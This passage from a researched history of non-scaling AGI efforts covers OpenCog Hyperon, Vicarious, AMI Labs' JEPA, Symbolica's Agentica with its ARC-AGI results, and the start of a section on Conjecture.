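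The schedule for Hyperon also slipped. In October 2023 the team planned to release an alpha, or early test version, around the end of March 2024. The version it named Alpha 1 came out about 20 months late, in November 2025, although outsiders could use the open-source code in the meantime. Proposed demonstrations included an assistant that plays Minecraft and a study of flies that live five to eight times as long as normal. The researchers wanted to use PLN to work out which of the flies' advantages might carry over to humans. This is a sensible use for a reasoner that can work with little data, but no measured result has come to light.

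### Paying for it with tokens

OpenCog relied on small, varied funding sources, including the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Hanson Robotics, a foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Google also paid students to work on the code for two summers.

In December 2017 SingularityNET raised about $36 million in roughly a minute by selling a digital token named AGI. Buyers could use the tokens to pay for AI services in an online marketplace it was building. The sum is more than three times what CIFAR's neural network programme spent in ten years, but this comparison overstates Hyperon's funding advantage, because the money also had to pay for the marketplace and the CIFAR researchers had salaries and grants from elsewhere.

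Token funding creates different incentives from a research grant. A grant agency can ask for results before it pays again, whereas token holders gain mainly when other people want to buy the token, and an ambitious announcement probably raises demand more than a mediocre test score does. The token also gives the researchers a reason to tie their work to a blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns what. MeTTa is meant to serve as a language for contracts on such a ledger, which takes engineering effort that doesn't help show that the reasoning works.

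Goertzel seems to have had reasons besides money for adopting blockchains. He was designing decentralised AI networks at Webmind in the 1990s because he didn't want a few powerful organisations to control early AGI. He jokes that if he had thought of a digital currency then, "Hyperon would be a far better funded project". There is no sign that anybody held back a test to protect the token's price, but the arrangement put little pressure on the team to run one.

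### Hyperon in 2025 and 2026

In *OpenCog Hyperon*, presented at the AGI conference in Reykjavik in August 2025, Goertzel (2025) described the framework as "a practical path" to AGI. That November, the ASI Alliance, which SingularityNET had formed with the companies Fetch.ai and CUDOS, announced Alpha 1 and a test version of its own blockchain. Goertzel said the Atomspace and MeTTa were now extremely fast and scalable, but the announcement gave no measurements. It limited the claim to "sparse, pattern-heavy tasks" and left denser work to later modules. An interview in DL News, a cryptocurrency publication, described the release as something developers could deploy, with one Atomspace spread over many computers.

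The theory was also unsettled more than two decades after Novamente began. The idea of synergy depends on a common formalism for connecting the different modules. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposed a particular kind of logic for this, but only as a "current hypothesis".

The main product of 2026 is Omega, a set of agents that combine a language model with Hyperon's symbolic memory and reasoning. According to SingularityNET, one agent, Max, has worked alongside about 60 AGI researchers since February, and another, Oma, has been active since April in an online community of more than 8,000 people. On 8 December SingularityNET gave the first 100 testers access to Omega Hive, in which users direct teams of such agents.

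Omega's most useful feature is probably that a user can trace a wrong answer to the belief behind it, see who supplied that belief and how confident they were, and add a correction. Suppose one source reports 6 successes in 10 trials and an independent one reports 24 in 30. The agent combines them into 30 in 40, or 0.75. If the sources share evidence, it keeps the more confident estimate instead of counting the same trials twice. Language models have no comparably explicit record of where their beliefs came from.

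Omega is still a change of direction. In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues wrote that language models were "far from the core of the Hyperon system", though they expected to combine the two. In Omega, every agent uses a language model. Goertzel says his own agents need less supervision than Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex did, and that Omega is "not yet a human-level AGI". Giving the same language model the same tasks with and without the symbolic parts would test whether those parts help, but no such comparison has been found.

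Hyperon's defenders attribute the long wait to a lack of money and infrastructure. Goertzel and colleagues note that neural networks also looked weak until somebody ran them at a large enough scale, and they hope that fast, distributed software will bring similar gains to other methods. Vepstas likewise writes that OpenCog has far more ideas than time or money. This reasonably explains the failure to build a large system, since a slow Atomspace limited what anyone could try, but it does much less to explain the lack of evidence for synergy. The smoking problem fits on any laptop, and researchers could have tested the parts separately and together on a dozen similarly small standard problems. Neural network researchers did gather early evidence of this kind, as LeCun's team showed that its networks improved with more data long before anyone could afford to train AlexNet.

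Goertzel has recently moved towards this view himself. After the 2026 AGI conference, he argued in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that tuning dozens of AI components inside one agent at the same time is intractable. Even 24 components with two versions each give nearly 17 million combinations. He proposes to start with a group of Omega agents, measure how they do on a set of tests, and improve them in small, supervised steps.

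## Vicarious and AMI Labs: other alternatives to scaling

Cycorp writes rules by hand and Ndea hopes to search for programs, but Vicarious and AMI Labs chose other alternatives to scaling. Vicarious, which Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded in California in 2010, tried to build some of the brain's assumptions about the world into a machine. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started about fifteen years later, still trains neural networks, but to predict something other than words.

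### Vicarious and the brain's assumptions

George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, explain why Vicarious wanted to find the assumptions the brain uses to learn. They start from the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result which implies that no learning method is efficient at every problem. A method learns quickly in one area because it makes assumptions that are true there, and each further assumption reduces the number of problems it can handle. People learn a wide range of things from few examples, so the brain's assumptions must be specific enough to make learning fast but general enough to cover that range.

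George and colleagues compared a neural network trained for one task to an animal adapted to its niche, such as a frog that is very good at catching flies. They thought no collection of such specialists would amount to general intelligence. They credited people's flexibility mostly to the neocortex, the newest part of the mammalian brain, which builds a model of the world that can answer many kinds of question. For example, someone who hears that Sally hammered a nail into the floor can picture the scene and say that the nail was vertical.

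Vicarious copied a feature of the brain only if it both matched a regularity in the world and made the computation easier. For example, the visual cortex handles outlines and surfaces in partly separate streams. This suits a world where most objects are smooth patches separated by edges, and it helps people recognise a rainbow-coloured banana the first time they see one. QR codes lack this structure, and people are bad at remembering them, though a neural network can learn to classify them.

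The result was the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN). It is a generative model rather than a standard neural network, despite its name. It describes how objects produce an image, then works backwards from an image to the objects. Its lower layers represent short pieces of outline, and its higher layers combine them into larger shapes. Sideways links keep neighbouring pieces joined, so a letter can bend without breaking up. Information also flows back down from the higher layers, so the model can revise how it reads a part of the image. For example, it may first read part of a smudged word as "m", then switch to "un" because, given the letters around it, that explains the whole image better.

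### Reading CAPTCHAs from a few examples

Vicarious tested RCN on text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out bots. People can read a new style of CAPTCHA without practice, so they test whether a system can generalise. In 2013 the company announced that it could solve CAPTCHAs 90 per cent of the time. Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, was unimpressed. According to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, he had received as many as 50 such claims in ten years.

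Vicarious published the details in the journal Science in October 2017. Its *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that a single model solved 66.6 per cent of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4 per cent of BotDetect's, 57.4 per cent of Yahoo's and 57.1 per cent of PayPal's. A model tuned to one style could reach 90 per cent. People get 87.4 per cent of reCAPTCHAs right, according to Inside Science, and a CAPTCHA counts as broken once a program can solve it 1 per cent of the time.

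RCN was trained for reCAPTCHA on five clean examples of each character. *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*, a Vice article, reports that the neural network compared with RCN scored 89.9 per cent but needed 2.3 million training images, and that its accuracy dropped severely when the letters were slightly further apart. The Science paper, quoted in *GOTCHA, CAPTCHA!* (Simanaitis, 2017), put the difference in training data at 50,000-fold. That figure probably counts every letter in every image. Five examples each of 52 upper- and lower-case letters make 260 letters, and 2.3 million images would contain about 53,000 times as many if each had six letters.

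The neural network was 23 points more accurate on ordinary reCAPTCHAs. It needed a lot of training data, but that mattered little here because a program can generate as many CAPTCHAs as needed. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes networks that became fast and very accurate by training on artificial CAPTCHAs. They were also brittle, but the researchers made them more robust by improving the program that generated the examples.

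RCN had a better result on a test of reading text in photographs of real scenes. According to the abstract reproduced in George's *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, it outperformed deep neural networks on this benchmark with a 300th of the data. It needed less data partly because of what Vicarious called "scaffolding", its built-in assumptions about outlines, surfaces and objects. Chollet's formula would count these as priors, but they at least apply to objects in general, which makes them much better than hand-written rules for each letter. Sutton's objection to built-in structure in computer vision still applies.

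George and colleagues admitted that a model built for many tasks might at first perform worse than models built for a single task. They expected it to do better eventually because it needed less data and generalised better. They were right that general-purpose models would do well, but so far the successful ones have been large neural networks.

### Schema Networks: learning the rules of Breakout

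Vicarious's other notable system of 2017 was much closer to a symbolic model. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, describe a program that learned rules of cause and effect in Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. (It is unrelated to the Schema harness for ARC-AGI-3.) Each rule, or schema, lists some conditions and predicts what follows from them in the next frame. A simplified, made-up set might look like this:

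```
ball moves up   if  ball is moving down AND paddle is just below it
ball moves up   if  ball is moving down AND brick is just below it
reward          if  ball touches brick AND brick is blue
```

A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, and any one rule that applies is enough to make its prediction come true. An object stays where it is unless a rule predicts that it will move.

The learner looks for rules that minimise this total:

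share of wrong predictions + C × number of conditions in the rules

The constant C sets how heavily complexity counts. The objective is close to the two-part total in minimum description length, but Kansky and colleagues chose C themselves instead of measuring both parts in bits. Finding the best set of rules exactly is impractical, so the learner adds rules one at a time. Each new rule must make no false predictions on the recorded frames and must account for some event that the earlier rules missed.

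The learner finds such a rule by temporarily giving each condition a weight between 0 and 1, so that a condition can be partly included. This turns a search through discrete combinations into linear programming, which computers can solve quickly. The weights usually came out as exactly 0 or 1, so each condition was either included in the rule or left out. Program search is hard because it has no gradient to guide it, and this method avoids that problem only for rules of this simple form.

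The program can then plan backwards from a reward. It gets the reward when the ball hits a brick, and the ball must bounce off the paddle to reach the brick, so the program looks for moves that put the paddle in the right place.

Kansky and colleagues trained Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout, or about 28 minutes at 60 frames a second. They compared it with A3C, a leading deep reinforcement learning method of the time, which was trained on 200,000 frames of the standard version. Then they changed the game and tested both systems without further training. For the last row of the table, both systems were instead trained on 200,000 frames in which bricks of the colours that reduced the score appeared in random places.

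| Change to the game | A3C, with object labels | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target that moves after each hit | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −17.52 | −0.11 |
| Bricks that cost points all on one side | 1.55 | 5.77 |

Raising the paddle by a few pixels was enough to make A3C play badly, because it had learned what to do in one layout. Schema Networks had learned how the ball and paddle behave, which stayed the same. The first four scores also favor A3C, because its figures average the best two of five training attempts, while those for Schema Networks average all five. Another neural method, designed to transfer learning between games, needed a lot of further training to handle the middle wall.

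An obvious objection is that Schema Networks never had to find the objects. Kansky and colleagues assumed that a separate vision system would do this, and in their experiments each pixel of an object came with one of 53 labels, such as a particular part of the paddle. A3C received similar labels and still did badly, so the labels alone don't explain the gap, but their form suited rules. Real cameras don't provide such labels, and deciding what counts as an object may well be the harder part of the problem. PoE-World, the system discussed on Ndea's podcast, had the same advantage eight years later.

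The game also involved no chance, and the learner could not handle data in which the same situation had two different outcomes. Kansky and colleagues acknowledged these limits and planned to extend the method to continuous and uncertain settings.

Schema Networks has much in common with Ndea's programme. In both, the machine finds short, readable rules from little data and plans with them. However, the rules in Schema Networks are lists of conditions about nearby objects, with no loops or reusable functions, so it could not represent even a simple sorting program. RCN also has explicit structure and learns from few examples, but it has less in common with Ndea because it stores shapes and probabilities instead of programs.

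George and colleagues wanted to combine these ideas with causal inference, program learning and gradient descent. But they rejected the common neuro-symbolic plan, in which neural networks turn pixels into symbols and a reasoner then works with those symbols. Telling "m" from "un" already takes some reasoning, so they doubted that perception and thought could be separated that cleanly. If they are right, leaving perception to an ordinary neural network, as Ndea's 2025 design did, could be a mistake.

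### From general intelligence to warehouse robots

Vicarious was a robotics business by February 2020, when it announced a $50 million funding round (Vicarious, *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty*, 2020). It rented out robots for jobs such as stacking pallets, picking and packing, according to Megwai's *Intrinsic has agreed to acquire Vicarious, a trailblazing robotics company* (2022). George and his colleagues were still writing about general intelligence in October 2020, so the research had not stopped, but customers were paying for robots that did narrower work.

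In April 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to buy Vicarious. The startup had raised $250 million since 2010 from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Samsung, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022). Neither side disclosed the price, and The American Bazaar still had no figure in 2026, so it is unclear whether the investors got their money back.

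Intrinsic took on Phoenix and a team of engineers and business staff, while George and a smaller group joined DeepMind. Ticong, Ekpotu and Abdullahi (2026) report in *Google Brings Robotics Startup Intrinsic In-House to Boost AI* that Alphabet moved Intrinsic into Google in March 2026 to bring it closer to DeepMind and the Gemini models. Both parts of Vicarious therefore ended up at Google, which has done as much as any company to scale neural networks.

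### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun has stronger ties to deep learning than any other founder in this history. He developed the convolutional network, which cheque readers used in the 1990s, and spent 12 years running AI research at Meta. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) summarises LeCun's view that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence.

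He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot can learn from all the text online. A rough calculation shows why he thinks so. If a child is awake for 11 hours a day and the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, then after four years the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in about 115 trillion bytes. The 10 trillion word-pieces of training text in the earlier example take up 20 trillion bytes, less than a fifth as much.

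The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of those bytes repeat what the child has just seen. Children born blind also grow up with ordinary common sense. Still, the argument is nearly the reverse of Chollet's complaint about data, since LeCun thinks language models get too little of the right kind.

LeCun also argues that a system cannot act sensibly unless it can predict what its actions will do. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of the field, traces this idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions in it before taking them. Researchers now call such a model a world model. The overview describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave reasonable routes but did badly when it had to take a detour,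 apparently because it had no usable map of the city.

That is fair evidence about a model trained on directions alone, but weaker evidence about current models, which can plan ahead in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Those games, however, take place on a small grid with few legal moves. Success there doesn't settle LeCun's claim, which is about cameras and robots, where everything is continuous and noisy.

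Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told 蒋's source that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. She also said that nobody knows what such a model should contain or whether it would produce general intelligence.

### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

LeCun proposed his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to summarize its input. JEPA learns to predict the embedding of what comes next rather than every detail of it.

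Suppose a network is trained to predict video of a ball rolling predictably past a tree with randomly fluttering leaves. The leaves cover 1,000 pixels, each of which is black (0) or white (1) at random. To minimise its squared error, the network can do no better than guess 0.5 for each of these pixels, which produces a grey blur and an error of 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. If the ball covers ten pixels, putting it in completely the wrong place adds an error of only about 20, so most of the error comes from the leaves, which the network can never learn to predict.

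JEPA avoids this in the following way:

1. One network, the encoder, turns the current frame into an embedding. Ideally this keeps only the ball's position and speed, say (2, 1).
2. An encoder also turns the next frame into an embedding, here (3, 1).
3. A second network, the predictor, tries to calculate the second embedding from the first. A robot's predictor also receives the action that the robot took in between.
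4. Gradient descent adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the predicted embedding and the real one.

Training favours an encoder that omits the leaves because that makes the predictor's task easy. But an encoder that omits everything makes the task even easier. If every frame becomes (0, 0), the prediction is always perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it by penalising embeddings that don't vary enough from frame to frame, or by making the next frame's encoder a running average of the other encoder, so that it changes only slowly.

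To plan, the system tries out possible actions in the predictor, without having to generate images of the future. Suppose the ball is at (2, 1), the goal is to reach position 5 after two steps, and a push adds 1 to the speed before the ball moves. Without a push, the ball reaches position 4. Pushing only at the first step takes it to 6, and pushing only at the second takes it to 5, so the system waits one step and then pushes.

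Language models don't have the same trouble with uncertainty, because they can give a separate probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible next word-pieces. By contrast, a patch of 1,000 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many to list. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that generative methods have been astonishingly successful with language but work poorly on unpredictable sensor data.

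Modern video generators weaken this argument somewhat. They generate one possible future in sharp detail instead of a blurry average of them all, and several companies hope to use them as world models. AMI's Pascale Fung argued at a machine learning conference in July 2026 that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over them, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026). JEPA does avoid the work of generating details such as leaves, but it risks dropping details that are important but hard to predict, such as whether a child will run into the road in front of a driver. LeCun's 2022 design includes an extra variable that can represent several possible futures, though making it work well is a research problem.

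### A billion dollars and few results

AMI stands for Advanced Machine Intelligence. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company hoped to raise €500 million (about $586 million), with LeCun as executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health technology company Nabla, as chief executive. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Ignoring inflation, the amount raised is more than the Fifth Generation project, Cyc and Vicarious spent or raised combined. The investors included Samsung and Bezos, who had both backed Vicarious, as well as Nvidia and, according to Singapore EDB, Singapore's state investment company Temasek.

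The founding team also includes Fung and the computer vision researcher Saining Xie. Michael Rabbat is vice-president for world models. The lab has offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore, according to Metavert's *AMI Labs*.

The best evidence for the method is V-JEPA 2, which Meta researchers including LeCun published in 2025, before the company was founded. The model was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down, for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, but a million hours of video is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so the system was still far less efficient than the child in LeCun's argument.

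Since then there has been little to judge AMI by. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May gave a proof about JEPA's training target but found that current models were still brittle. In September Rabbat said that AMI was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a machine-made summary of a TechCrunch article. AMI had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. Begeek's *World models* (2026) adds that even some partners and suppliers of such companies don't know exactly what they are working on, and suggests that the companies fear giving competitors ideas. No product or benchmark score from AMI's own models is publicly known. This does not count heavily against a company about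 a year old, and Ndea has not shown more either.

Like the symbolic labs, AMI thinks an intelligent system needs a model of how the world works, separate from the part that chooses actions, and should plan by trying out actions in that model. It also hopes to learn new tasks from few trials. But AMI's model is made of embeddings, which nobody can read as rules, so a person who wanted to know why a robot dropped a cup would find only numbers. The advantage is that every part of JEPA is a neural network that gradient descent can adjust, so AMI has a gradient to follow, which Ndea is still looking for. If the method works, the natural next step will be to make the networks larger and train them on more video.

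## Symbolica: from new mathematical foundations to tools for language models

George Morgan, who founded Symbolica in 2022, also planned to keep neural networks, but he wanted mathematics to determine how engineers build them. He had worked at Tesla for four years, eventually as a senior engineer on its self-driving software, and came to doubt that ever larger models would make the cars drive themselves. According to *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit* (Goldman, 2024), he left after failing to persuade Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, that he was right.

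### A promise to beat the transformer

Symbolica came out of secrecy in April 2024 with $33 million in funding. Goldman called the whole sum a Series A round, but VentureBeat reported that it included earlier seed money. *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*, a Reuters story by Tong, put the new round at $31 million; the other $2 million was the seed investment. Khosla Ventures led the round, with Day One Ventures, General Catalyst, Abstract Ventures and Buckley Ventures also investing.

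Symbolica was a cheap second bet for Vinod Khosla, who had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019 and still expected it to succeed. He told Goldman that he was "relatively bullish" on Morgan's idea, though he admitted that he didn't understand the mathematics.

Morgan was much less cautious. He promised "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer" and said he was "exceedingly confident" that it would work. He told VentureBeat that a model with reasoning built into its structure could be much smaller and would need much less data than one that had to learn the structure by brute computation. The business plan followed from this claim. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman’s approach to AI* that Symbolica would build a coding tool and design custom architectures that customers would use to train their own small models. McKay gave early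 2025 as the date for the coding assistant in *Symbolica Raises $31M to Redesign AI with Structured Reasoning*.

The mathematics was category theory, which was the company's second plan. Symbolica's research leads, Bruno Gavranović and Paul Lessard, explained this in a comment on John Baez's mathematics blog post *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024). Morgan had raised the seed money for hypergraph rewriting. A hypergraph is a set of points in which one link can join any number of points, and rewriting repeatedly replaces small pieces of it according to rules. Hypergraph rewriting turned out to be unviable as a way to learn, and the company switched to category theory only about five months before the launch.

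### How a requirement can fix a network's design

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B followed by an arrow from B to C always gives an arrow from A to C. For example, the objects might be kinds of data, and the arrows might be functions that turn one kind into another. Category theory mostly ignores what is inside the objects and studies how the arrows combine. This suits neural networks because a network is a long chain of functions.

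Engineers can describe a neural network by the requirements it must meet or by the calculations it performs. In *Position*, a 2024 paper written with researchers at Google DeepMind, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues propose using category theory to get from the requirements to the calculations.

Suppose a network has to estimate the cost of delivering two items from their weights, x₁ and x₂. The order in which the shop lists the items should make no difference. A simple layer calculates ax₁ + bx₂, where a and b are parameters, so the requirement is:

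ax₁ + bx₂ = ax₂ + bx₁

Moving everything to one side gives (a − b)(x₁ − x₂) = 0. This has to hold for every pair of weights, including unequal ones, so a must equal b. The layer becomes a(x₁ + x₂), with one parameter instead of two. An ordinary network would have to learn from examples that order is irrelevant, whereas this one ignores order whatever the value of a. The advantage grows with the length of the list because longer lists have more possible orders (3,628,800 for ten different items).

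Geometric deep learning, an established theory, already covers this case and others that involve symmetry. If a layer must respond in the same way wherever an object appears in a picture, similar algebra produces the convolutional network that LeCun used to read cheques. So some kinds of built-in structure have worked very well, even if Sutton is right about other kinds.

The paper's contribution is to extend the method to operations that aren't symmetries. Swapping two items twice restores the original list, but many steps in a computer program lose information or change the size of the data. One example is a function that works through a list item by item:

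```
f(empty list)       = start
f(first item, rest) = step(first item, f(rest))
```

If start is 0 and step is addition, the list 4, 7, 2 gives 4 + (7 + (2 + 0)) = 13. If step is a small neural network, the same two equations describe a recurrent neural network, which applies the same parameters to every item, so it can take lists of any length.

This is directly relevant to Chollet's complaint that a network trained to sort five numbers needs retraining to sort ten. If step inserts an item into its proper place in a sorted list, the two equations give a sorting program for lists of any length. But they guarantee only that the network repeats the same step, which it still has to learn. If it places each item correctly 99 per cent of the time, it will sort a list of 100 items correctly only about 37 per cent of the time.

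Gavranović and colleagues derive several familiar kinds of network in this way. They also prove that the rules for copying one set of parameters to many places, as a recurrent network does, follow from their definitions. They conjecture, but do not prove, the exact correspondence between a description of one step and a description of the whole network. They also hypothesize that future networks could be restricted to producing valid arguments or well-formed code. The main text contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence for the claim that mattered most to investors, that a network designed like this needs less data than a transformer.

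In the discussion on Baez's blog, Gavranović gave a reason to expect a saving. He cited studies in which transformers learned symmetries well but failed at recursion, which f above relies on. An architecture with recursion built in might avoid that failure. A language model can also avoid it by writing a recursive program for a computer to run, and Symbolica's main product now relies on this method.

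The theorists' influence didn't last. Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, writes that Morgan was never fully convinced by category theory and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the category theorists, and another resigned. Baez is friends with many category theorists in AI, and his account is hard to check because nondisclosure agreements prevent those who left from giving their own.

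### Agentica

In December 2025 Symbolica released Agentica, open-source software that lets existing language models act by writing and running code. Symbolica's *Beyond Code Mode* (2025) explains the design. Language models usually act through separate requests called tool calls. To find out what each of 500 customers has spent, a model would request each customer's orders in turn and read every reply. With Agentica, it writes a short program that loops through all the customers, and reads only the totals. The programming session stays open, so the model can store results there instead of keeping everything in its prompt. The model can also start other agents and give each of them part of the data.

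Agentica users can specify the type of result an agent must return, such as a customer record. The agent can't finish until it returns one or reports an error. Types connect Agentica to the company's mathematical interests, but they guarantee only the form of the answer, so a customer record with the wrong address would pass.

Symbolica has tested Agentica by running the same model with and without it, a comparison SingularityNET does not appear to have made for Omega. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding obscure facts in a collection of documents, GPT-5 scored 77.11 per cent with Agentica and 73.25 per cent without it, with the same search tools in both cases. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports larger gains on the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

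| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle alone | Cost per puzzle with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |

GPT-5.2's score without Agentica covers only 107 of the puzzles. Counting the other 13 as failures would lower it to 53.33 per cent.

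Agentica adds fewer points as the models improve, mostly because fewer puzzles are left to solve. With an agent of 350 lines of code, it consistently eliminated a substantial share of the failures, about 30 per cent for both Claude models and between 26 and 36 per cent for GPT-5.2, depending on how one treats the missing puzzles. Still, switching from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have improved the score far more than adding Agentica to Opus 4.5, at little more than a third of the cost.

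Symbolica ran the tests on these public puzzles itself, so ARC Prize doesn't count the scores as verified. But the code is public, and anyone could repeat the Opus 4.6 run for about $830.

On the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 36.08 per cent on the 25 public games, again with Opus 4.6, for $1,005 in total. The company called the score "unverified". Its agent completed seven games and 113 of the 182 levels. Symbolica compared this with Opus 4.6 without Agentica, which scored 0.25 per cent for $8,900.

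Hacker News users disagreed about how general the result was. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv reported that the developers denied having built their harness for ARC. A user named fchollet, presumably Chollet, answered that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Both could be right, since Agentica is a general tool but this agent's instructions could still be written for the games. The lead was brief, and by July ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed one agent at 99.9 per cent on the public games for $654 and another at 100 per cent for $2,986, both self-reported.

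### Does the original programme continue?

Symbolica's *Neural + Symbolic*, on the company's website, describes a plan to build a general program synthesis engine on a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" (an LLM is a large language model). The company chose program synthesis and theorem proving because it thinks they are the narrow field most likely to lead to general reasoning. It admits that it has "not yet solved" the problem and that "success is not guaranteed", but says it is building the solution piece by piece, starting with Agentica. Symbolica's job advertisement *AI Agent Engineer* calls Agentica "the latest expression of this vision".

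This argument has some merit, since a program synthesis engine would need a safe place to run code and a way to pass typed results between its parts, and Agentica has both. But Agentica works with any language model, according to Symbolica's *Intelligence, Redefined*, so its success can't show whether a categorical architecture would learn from less data. Judging by the costs, Agentica also uses more computation on ARC-AGI-2 than the model alone, although Symbolica originally promised to use less.

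All five posts on Symbolica's blog between December 2025 and March 2026 are about Agentica, and no benchmark score for a categorical model is publicly known. In 2024 Gavranović and Lessard mentioned a working text model that, unlike most language models, didn't generate its output one word at a time, but its results aren't public either. Agentica has meanwhile moved towards consumers. Symbolica's *Introducing Agentica* (2026) presents a version for people who don't write code, and one of its examples is an agent that watches for designer fashion sales in London.

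### Why a research bet becomes a layer on top

Nothing public shows that Symbolica's investors asked for this change, but a company in its position would have good reasons to make it. Symbolica had 16 people in April 2024. At the $500,000 per person per year assumed earlier for Ndea, $31 million would pay them for less than four years. A new architecture may earn nothing until it works, and it then has to beat models that improved throughout its development. Software built on those models can be ready in months, and it improves with each new model at no cost to the company.

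The models had also improved. In 2024 Morgan told Goldman that transformers were "not really that good at coding", but Agentica depends entirely on their ability to code. By late 2025, a company that wanted machines to reason by writing programs could rent a model that already did so, and it made sense to use one.

Companies whose products sit beneath such a layer can copy it. Symbolica said in its launch post that Anthropic and Cloudflare had already explored letting models call tools through code. Stronger models also need less help. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and patrol movements. This supports Symbolica's view that code is a good way for a model to act, but it also reduces the need for Symbolica's tools.

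A commercial product can help a research programme if it uses the programme's method. Banks paid for a cheque-reading system that contained LeCun's neural network, and each cheque the network read was a small test of neural networks. Agentica's customers test Agentica and someone else's language model. Their fees might pay for research on categorical architectures, but the company won't learn from their experience whether the architectures work.

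Two other firms have kept symbolic reasoning in their products. David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team behind Watson, the winner of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, later founded Elemental Cognition to build AI that reasons reliably and can explain itself. One of its products plans round-the-world trips for the airline alliance oneworld, whose tickets have rules about the number of flights and the direction of travel. A language model turns the traveller's wishes into formal constraints, and a symbolic reasoner looks for a route that satisfies them all. William Tunstall-Pedoe, whose earlier company Evi contributed to Amazon's Alexa, also promises accurate, explainable answers at Unlikely AI, which offers its technology to businesses that have to justify their decisions, such as insurers.

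Customers of these firms have a reason to pay for explicit rules, because a nearly valid ticket is useless. As in Lenat and Marcus's proposal for Cyc, the weak point is translating ordinary language into formal terms. If the system mistranslates a request to avoid night flights, the traveller could get a valid trip full of them. The most useful measurement would be how often such mistakes happen, but no independent figure has been found for either company.

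## Conjecture: the argument that readable systems would be safer

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in 2022. They wanted readable AI because they feared that unreadable AI would end in catastrophe, whereas Ferrucci's and Tunstall-Pedoe's customers pay for explicit rules because mistakes are expensive. Conjecture's backers included Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, according to its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023). Leahy and Black knew scaled deep learning well. In 2020 they had helped start EleutherAI, which built some of the earliest open large language models.

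### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* set out the plan in February 2023. It uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works in a way nobody understands. AI companies usually give their systems new abilities by adding more Magic, through bigger networks and more training. Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic as possible and to keep track of which parts of the system contained it. The finished system would solve problems with the same kind of reasoning a person uses, whatever its underlying hardware or code.

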